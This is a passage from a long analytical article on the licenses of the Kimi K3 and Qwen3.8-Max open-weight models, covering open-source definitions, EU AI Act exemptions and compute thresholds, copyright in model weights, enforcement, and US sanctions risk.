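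The revenue threshold raises another problem under criterion 5, which bars discrimination against persons or groups. If two hosts run identical businesses, one may need an agreement only because it belongs to a larger corporate group. The Initiative wants "the maximum diversity of persons and groups" to be equally eligible to take part, and it makes no exception for companies with high revenue.

Criterion 1, on free redistribution, is less straightforward because it protects the right to sell or give away copies of a program, while a host sells answers without passing on a copy. A charge for hosting is therefore not a charge for redistribution. But a large cloud company needs an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose," which would include selling copies on a disk. Qwen's Community License explicitly covers such sales by including distribution and sale in its definition of "Use."

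| Term in the license | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agreement for hosts (and, for Alibaba, makers of work assistants) | 6: no restriction on fields of use | Fails |
| Separate agreement before commercial use | 7: no additional license | Fails |
| Group revenue threshold | 5: no discrimination against persons or groups | Fails |
| Separate agreement before selling copies | 1: free redistribution | Fails for the companies covered |
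| Model's name on the user interface | 10: no dependence on a style of interface | Doubtful |

The last row is doubtful because the Initiative wrote criterion 10 mainly against licenses that require users to click "I agree." It reasoned that some programs run where no pop-up can appear. The duty to display a model's name raises the same problem with an API, which has no screen to show the name on.

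The clause doesn't apply to small companies, but the license still isn't open source for them, because the definition concerns the rights of everyone who might receive the program. The license would still fail the definition if the threshold were $5 billion instead of $50 million.

### The test for AI

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which applies to weights as well as complete systems. It requires that anyone be free to study, modify and share them, and to use them for any purpose "without having to ask for permission." The clause on separate agreements therefore doesn't meet this definition either.

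Even if Alibaba deleted the clause, it would still have a problem meeting the AI definition, which also requires a developer to publish its training code and enough information about the training data for others to understand and recreate the system (Jasser, 2026, *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*). Alibaba did not disclose its training data or methods when it launched the flagship, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

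Many models with permissive licenses have the same problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an open-source license, Apache 2.0, but it meets the 2024 definition only if Alibaba also publishes how it trained the model. Jasser and his co-authors use a stricter standard that requires the training data itself to be public. They name only a few models that meet it, including OLMo from the Allen Institute, an American research organization.

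### What the companies call their models

Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" in its materials, and Willison credits the company for this. Alibaba's wording varies. On the flagship's download page, Qwen places the model in an "open-model family" and describes an "open release," but doesn't use the term "open source." On August 3, according to Zhang, Alibaba said it would make the flagship's weights publicly available and would open-source the 27-billion-parameter model. Alibaba later chose licenses that match this distinction.

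The Chinese wording is looser. 凤凰网's report on the announcement by Alibaba Cloud's ModelScope describes the release as the first time a Max-class model had "开源权重," literally "open-source weights." Chinese writers often use 开源 for any release of weights, so this isn't necessarily a claim about the license. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* calls the flagship 开源 but also reports that it has a custom commercial license.

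钛媒体's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次* reports that Alibaba open-sourced "the Qwen3.8 series" under Apache 2.0, then adds that it had already open-sourced the flagship's weights. A reader could easily be misled into thinking the Apache license covers both. eWeek reports that Alibaba also calls Qwen the world's most-downloaded open-source model family, although the flagship and Flash-Next both have restrictive licenses.

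### How much the label matters

Jasser thinks the misuse of the term "open source" matters a great deal. He calls it "open-washing," in which a company benefits from open source's good reputation without providing the transparency behind it. His main concern is education. The Kimi app refused to answer his question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and when he asked for a teaching app about major protests in history, the result included none from China. People with the weights can test what a model avoids, but they can't tell whether the developer left those events out of the training data.

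Jasser published this two days before Moonshot released K3's weights, and he acknowledges that the app may filter answers the model itself would give. His argument is also about secret training data, which would be as much of a problem under an MIT license. That argument is a good reason to care about the 2024 definition, but it has little bearing on whether large hosts should need an agreement.

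A better argument against calling K3 and Qwen3.8-Max open source is that customers who relied on the label would overestimate how many alternative suppliers there could be. A customer may choose an open-source model because any other company can offer it if the developer raises its prices or closes its service. With these two models, the large cloud companies best equipped to do this need the developer's consent.

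However, the restriction will never affect most users. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that anyone with enough computing power can download and run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, and that the license restricts one key type of use. A university can study the weights, and a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines. For both, K3 is in practice close to an MIT-licensed model and very different from a closed one.

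The term "open-weight" fits both sides of this argument because it means that people can get the model, but not necessarily use it however they like. In Hugging Face's *I was here!!! Bemol*, a discussion thread about K3, one user insists on "Open Weight, not Open Source." Another replies that K3 isn't even open-weight, because large companies need Moonshot's permission to serve it. That goes too far, because anyone can still download the weights.

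### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The open-source label can have legal consequences in Europe. The AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this definition covers companies outside Europe and applies even if the model is free to download. Alibaba is therefore the provider of the Qwen models it uploads to Hugging Face. A European host that runs an unmodified copy normally isn't the provider, because Alibaba has already placed the model on the market.

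A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for models under a free and open-source license, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, as a table in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* shows, so an exempt developer still can't keep its training data entirely secret.

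### How the Commission would read these licenses

Under the guidelines, a provider can't use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of an exempt model or charge for it. The Commission's examples of terms that disqualify a license include a limit on the number of users, such as requiring a company to get another license once its monthly users pass a certain figure. Alibaba's 2024 license for Qwen2.5-72B had such a rule. Another example is a requirement to obtain "separate commercial licences for specific use cases," which closely matches the Qwen3.8-Max license's clauses on Model as a Service and AI Work Assistants.

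Requiring a separate license for specific uses is enough by itself to disqualify the flagship's license, so Alibaba wouldn't gain much by pointing out that its threshold is based on revenue while the Commission's example is based on users. Flash-Next has no threshold, but its license is disqualified for the same reason.

Recital 103, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also excludes components that a developer provides for a price or otherwise monetizes. The Commission counts a license as monetization if it allows free academic use but requires payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. Alibaba has a better argument here, since a separate license could in principle be free. That argument would be very weak if Alibaba asked large hosts for a share of their revenue, as Reuters's sources said it planned to. Even if Alibaba passed the monetization test, its license would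 still restrict use.

The Commission allows terms that ensure credit for the developer, so the attribution clause is probably acceptable. Kimi K2's license had no other special condition, so it may well have qualified as open source under EU law, but K3's almost certainly doesn't.

The Commission's test is more lenient than the Initiative's in that it doesn't require developers to reveal how they trained the model, and it allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, which criterion 6 does not. Neither difference helps the Qwen or Kimi licenses qualify, because requiring large sellers to get permission has nothing to do with safety.

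The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so Alibaba would take a risk by relying on a different reading. Losing the exemption would give Alibaba more duties, but it wouldn't make the license unlawful or require Alibaba to change it.

### Why the license matters more for the smaller model

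The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk," the Act's category for models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, a developer would have all the duties even if it released the model under the MIT license.

Alibaba hasn't published the figure for its flagship, but a common formula gives a rough estimate:

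training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The guidelines use this formula for dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. For a mixture of experts, it is better to count only the parameters active for each token. The flagship has 95 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 570 billion operations, and 10²⁵ operations would cover roughly 17.5 trillion tokens.

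Flash-Next has only 6 billion active parameters out of 125 billion, according to TNW's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026). It would reach the line at about 280 trillion tokens. (Using all 125 billion parameters would give 13 trillion tokens, but that would count a great deal of computation that never happens.)

Alibaba hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used to train either model. For comparison, two of the small language models used as examples in the Commission's guidelines, with 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters, were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. The table applies that token count to larger models. Kimi K3 has about 103 billion active parameters, according to 华尔街见闻.

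| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations | Operations if trained on 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 103 billion | 16 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95 billion | 17.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 6 billion | 280 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is therefore probably above the threshold. To stay below it, Alibaba would have had to train its largest model on less than half as much text as those two small models. The true total is also likely to be higher than the formula's estimate, because the Commission counts later training and the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards.

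Flash-Next is almost certainly below the line, so its license decides whether Alibaba gets the exemption. TNW concluded when Alibaba released the model that the license might not qualify, and the Commission's examples suggest that it very probably doesn't. Qwen3.8-27B is probably below the line too, but its Apache license qualifies, so Alibaba can claim the exemption for that model. Alibaba's sale of access through its own cloud shouldn't prevent this, because the Commission accepts optional paid services alongside a free model.

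### What Alibaba has to do

The table assumes that the flagship is above 10²⁵ operations and the other two models are below it.

| Duty | Qwen3.8-27B | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
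| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties | No | No | Yes |

The systemic-risk duties are the most demanding. Alibaba would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It would have to send the notification within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it, which can be before training ends.

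Alibaba could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, despite the computation used to train it. Its own publicity would make that harder to argue. According to TNW, Alibaba called Qwen3.8 the world's second-best model, and in Qwen's published results it beats three leading American models on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research. The duties would continue to apply while the Commission considered the argument. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk category if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

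The Commission gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026, ten days before Alibaba published the flagship's weights. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What a European company has to do

A European company that fine-tunes a Qwen model usually doesn't become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so only if it changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

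If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it can use a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, enough to train Alibaba's flagship on about 5.8 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 1/5,800 of that.

For other models, the fixed limit is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations. A company training Flash-Next further would reach it at about 0.9 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained Flash-Next on 36 trillion tokens and published that number, the limit would rise to 12 trillion. Few companies will do enough training for this to matter, but those that do face a stricter limit because Alibaba hasn't published the number.

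A company that crosses the limit becomes the provider of the modified version. It must document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also has the systemic-risk duties for its version.

The company could hardly avoid the documentation duties by releasing its version of Flash-Next for free. Qwen's conditions also cover derivative works, so the company can't give everyone the unrestricted rights that the exemption requires. It could avoid the duties by releasing a version of Qwen3.8-27B for free, because it could grant those rights.

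Most European companies will instead build a Qwen model into a product, such as a customer-service system, and must follow the Act's separate rules for AI systems. They benefit if Alibaba has no exemption, because Alibaba must then give them information about the model's abilities and limits. If it doesn't, they can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

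## Can Alibaba enforce the terms, and what could stop payment?

Alibaba would struggle to win a lawsuit in the United States or Europe against a large host that sold Qwen3.8-Max without a license, because copyright law may not protect a model's weights. Many large companies will probably ask for a license anyway, since they want Alibaba's help and can't easily tell their own customers that they ignored its terms. The US government could also block American hosts from paying a Chinese developer, even when both sides want the deal.

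### How a broken condition becomes infringement

Copyright lets the owner of a program control copying. The owner can permit copying on certain conditions, and anyone who copies the program without meeting them infringes the copyright.

The leading American example is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. Robert Jacobsen gave away model railroad software under an open-source license that required anyone who passed it on to credit the authors and describe any changes. Matthew Katzer's company used parts of it in a commercial product and did neither. The company argued that Jacobsen could sue at most for breach of contract, but the court treated the terms as conditions on the permission to copy, so violating them could infringe his copyright. This mattered because Jacobsen charged nothing for the software and would have struggled to prove that he had lost money,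 whereas a copyright owner can ask a court to order the copying to stop.

Some license terms are only promises. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that breaking a term is infringement only if the term is tied to something copyright controls, such as copying. The clause on separate agreements would probably pass this test. The Kimi K3 License and the Qwen Community License grant rights "subject to the following conditions," and a host has to copy the weights onto the machines that run the model. A cloud company that copied the weights without the required agreement would be in much the same position as Katzer, if somebody owns a copyright in the weights.

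### Does anyone own the weights?

Henderson and Lemley think that copyright usually doesn't protect model weights in the United States. American copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Alibaba's engineers chose the data and the methods, but nobody wrote any of the 2.4 trillion numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably one, since their only purpose is to turn a prompt into an answer.

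Alibaba could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no person can read it. It could add that a host copies the whole file of weights rather than borrowing an idea from it. But object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, as Henderson and Lemley point out, and weights are not. The argument against protection seems stronger, though American courts have yet to settle the question. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes copyright in weights as unlikely and finds no settled precedent.

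Alibaba would have a stronger claim over its software, which copyright probably does protect. But a host may not need any of it to run the model. The flagship's download contains weights and configuration files, and Qwen recommends running them with programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which also run other developers' models.

The objections in Europe are similar. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* adds that EU law denies copyright where a technical function dictates a work's form, and a weight can be expressed only as a number. According to the article, a more promising basis for protection is a separate EU right covering databases whose makers invested heavily in them. Whether this right covers weights is uncertain, because the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on gathering existing material toward that investment, but not money spent on creating the material.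 Training looks more like creation, although the article argues that it could count as organizing information already in the training data.

The database right wouldn't help Alibaba or Moonshot in any case, because it belongs only to makers based in the EU. The French developer Mistral could try to use it against a host that ignored its terms.

Chinese courts may be more favorable to Alibaba. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the video app Douyin against the maker of a rival camera app for copying the structure and parameters of a Douyin model for image effects. The court relied on unfair competition law, so the ruling does not establish copyright in weights. Unlike Alibaba, which invites everyone to download Qwen, Douyin had also not offered its model to the public. A Chinese court might still see a large cloud company that ignored the license as taking unfair advantage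 of Alibaba's investment. Alibaba's home city, Hangzhou, has one of the three internet courts that Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes as China's main testing grounds for AI copyright, but their best-known cases concern who owns AI-generated content rather than rights in model weights.

### What a contract would add

If Alibaba has no copyright to rely on, it has to show that the host agreed to its terms and then broke them. American courts readily enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, but are much less willing to enforce terms that merely appear on a site. The flagship's Hugging Face page shows no such button. Under Alibaba's 2024 Qwen license, anyone who used the model counted as having accepted the license, but the K3 License and the Community License have no similar sentence. Still, a host would find it awkward to deny knowing the terms, especially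 if it had already emailed Alibaba about a license.

A contract also binds only the parties to it. On Hugging Face, a user called dudeman2512 offers *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*, a copy of the flagship at half the original size. The description names the Qwen model it came from but no license terms. NVIDIA, as noted earlier, names its own agreement as the governing terms for its compressed copy. If Alibaba has only a contract, a host that got the weights from one of these pages could say it never agreed to anything with Alibaba. A copyright would still bind that host, because copyright binds everyone and neither page could take it away.

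Federal copyright law can also override a contract, which lawyers call preemption. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for displaying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying, which copyright law governs. Alibaba could face the same objection because it may not own the model's weights.

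Many other American courts almost never let copyright law override a contract, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Ohio, takes a view closer to the New York court's. The law is less clear in the Ninth Circuit, which covers Washington State and California, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their headquarters.

According to Henderson and Lemley, a promise to pay makes preemption less likely, even in most of the stricter courts. But neither the K3 License nor the Community License contains such a promise. Both require a large host to get an agreement first, which Moonshot or Alibaba could refuse. Leaving out the price gave both companies freedom to negotiate, but it probably weakened any contract claim against a host that never signs.

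A signed agreement would be much stronger because the host would have promised to pay and clearly accepted the terms. Even Judge William Alsup, who took a broad view of preemption when he rejected a claim by the social network X, said he was not concerned with negotiated contracts between "two sophisticated parties." The license is therefore most useful to Alibaba as a way to get hosts to sign such an agreement.

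Without a signature, Alibaba would also have to prove what it had lost. If a cloud company sold $38.4 million of Qwen3.8-Max a year without a license, Alibaba might claim 30% of that, about $11.5 million. The company might argue that it would never have agreed to more than 10%, about $3.8 million. Agreements with other hosts would be the best evidence, but Alibaba has not published any.

The two sides might first have to argue over where the case should be heard. The K3 License and the Community License specify no governing law or court, and the Qwen3.8-Max License, which has the same MIT-style form, probably doesn't either. The 2024 Qwen license was governed by Chinese law and gave the courts of Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction. Copyright claims usually follow the law of the country where the copying took place, so a company that hosts the model in both Virginia and Shanghai could win in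 one country and lose in the other.

Developers have been reluctant to test these questions in court. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had sued for money or an injunction over its model terms. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting its leaked Llama model, but gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also describes the terms of open-weight licenses as often hard to enforce, although it is discussing rules against misuse rather than payment.

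Suing could do Alibaba more harm than good. Alibaba has not disclosed its training data, and an American defendant could demand to see it. If Alibaba lost its copyright claim, every other host would know it could probably ignore the license too. News coverage of the Qwen3.8-Max and K3 terms has described negotiations but no lawsuit.

### Finding a host that never asked

If a company sells access to Qwen3.8-Max by name, Alibaba can easily find it by searching the marketplaces and looking up the host's owner. The hardware needed to run the model also narrows the search, since even the smallest version that dudeman2512 made is 1,268 gigabytes.

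A fine-tuned copy under another name, running inside a coding assistant, is much harder to identify. Alibaba could compare the assistant's answers with its own model's, or check whether the assistant splits text into tokens the way Qwen does. But the smaller Qwen models, which anyone can use under Apache 2.0, may behave similarly. Alibaba would have to show that the assistant runs on the flagship, and it might need the provider's internal records or information from a former employee to do so.

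In March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2 in its Cursor coding assistant without crediting Kimi K2.5, the model it had used, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. Cursor earned far more than the threshold in K2.5's attribution clause, so Anysphere appears to have broken that clause unless Moonshot had agreed otherwise. Recording Law also reports that the Japanese company Rakuten released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original MIT license file. Outsiders can't know how many similar cases have not become public.

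Studies of Hugging Face suggest that developers often lose track of license terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a permissive license.

Even the simplest license conditions often go unmet. Of 4,077 models with permissive labels in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 3.2%, or about 130, came with both the license text and a copyright notice. The paper also found 907 applications that use one popular small model whose page lacks the license text, so the applications' developers had no text to pass on.

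These figures show that a license condition can easily be lost between the developer and the final product, but they are a poor guide to how often large hosts would refuse to pay. They count models and applications, most probably from individuals and small teams, and much of the problem may be carelessness. Custom licenses like Alibaba's are also hard to study this way. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) relies on the license labels that uploaders choose and counts "other" as unknown, because checking each custom text would take too long. A company that checks its own products with similar software could miss the $50 million condition for the same reason.

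### Why a large host might sign anyway

Amazon, Microsoft and Google negotiated with Moonshot instead of hosting K3 without a deal and using Henderson and Lemley's argument if they were sued. This is probably partly because of their own rules. A large cloud company has to tell business customers that it has the right to sell what it offers, and its legal department is unlikely to approve a product on the theory that the supplier's copyright may not exist. A lawsuit over a model that brings in a small part of its revenue would also be a nuisance, even if the company won.

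Moonshot and Alibaba can also offer hosts benefits that don't come with a download, such as help with running the model and early access to the next one. A host that ignored the license would probably lose both. Early access is valuable when customers want a new model on the day it comes out, but Alibaba has less to offer now that it has kept Qwen4-Max closed.

A host's best response to a high price is to offer another model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 probably has an MIT license, like Zhipu's earlier flagships, though a host should check the license file. DeepSeek V4-Pro has an MIT license. For work that doesn't need a flagship, Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-27B is free to host under Apache 2.0.

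Suppose a host would make $800,000 a month from Qwen3.8-Max before paying Alibaba, on sales of $3.2 million. If it could make $600,000 with GLM-5.3 on the same machines, it should pay Alibaba no more than $200,000 a month, or about 6% of its Qwen sales. A 30% share would come to $960,000, so the host would lose money on Qwen even if it had no other model to offer.

Switching is fairly easy for the host, because programs like vLLM can load either model. It is harder for customers who have adapted their prompts and software to Qwen and would have to retest them. Alibaba therefore has more leverage over hosts whose customers already depend on its model than over companies choosing which model to offer next.

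### What Washington could block

The US government has much clearer power to prohibit a revenue-sharing agreement with a Chinese company, which is an ordinary business transaction, than to ban the use of weights that a company has simply downloaded. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would allow such a ban because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information.

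What would happen to payments depends on the measure.

| US measure | Effect on a host's payments |
|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions that block dealings with the developer | American companies could not pay it or sign an agreement |
| Commerce Department order against a technology transaction (the ICTS rule) | Could block a particular agreement, and the payments under it |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Restricts exports of American technology to the developer, but does not in itself ban paying it |
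| Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies | Limits what the department may buy, but does not ban private payments |

The first two would prevent a large American host from selling the model under the license, which requires an agreement with the developer that American law would forbid. The host could stop selling the model, or keep selling it without permission and rely on the argument that nobody owns the weights. The developer would receive nothing in either case. A host below the revenue threshold needs no agreement, so it would have less to fear, although broad sanctions could make it cautious too.

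Moonshot has faced more direct threats. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of blacklisting it. It has also faced accusations over chips and over distillation, which here means training its models on outputs from Anthropic's models. Moonshot denies the distillation. The accusations could lead to sanctions without a court ruling on them, so an American host that signs a long agreement for K3 would want the right to leave if Moonshot were sanctioned.

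In a report published on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Under such a rule, a host could still pay Alibaba or Moonshot, but it would lose some customers, and a host that does a lot of government work might drop the models altogether.

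Treasury sanctions on Moonshot would not automatically apply to Alibaba. If only Moonshot were sanctioned, an American host would have to stop paying for K3 but could still sign an agreement for Qwen3.8-Max, and might be more interested in doing so because it could replace K3. Sanctions on Alibaba would also disrupt its international cloud and shopping businesses, and the lost license payments would be a small part of the damage.
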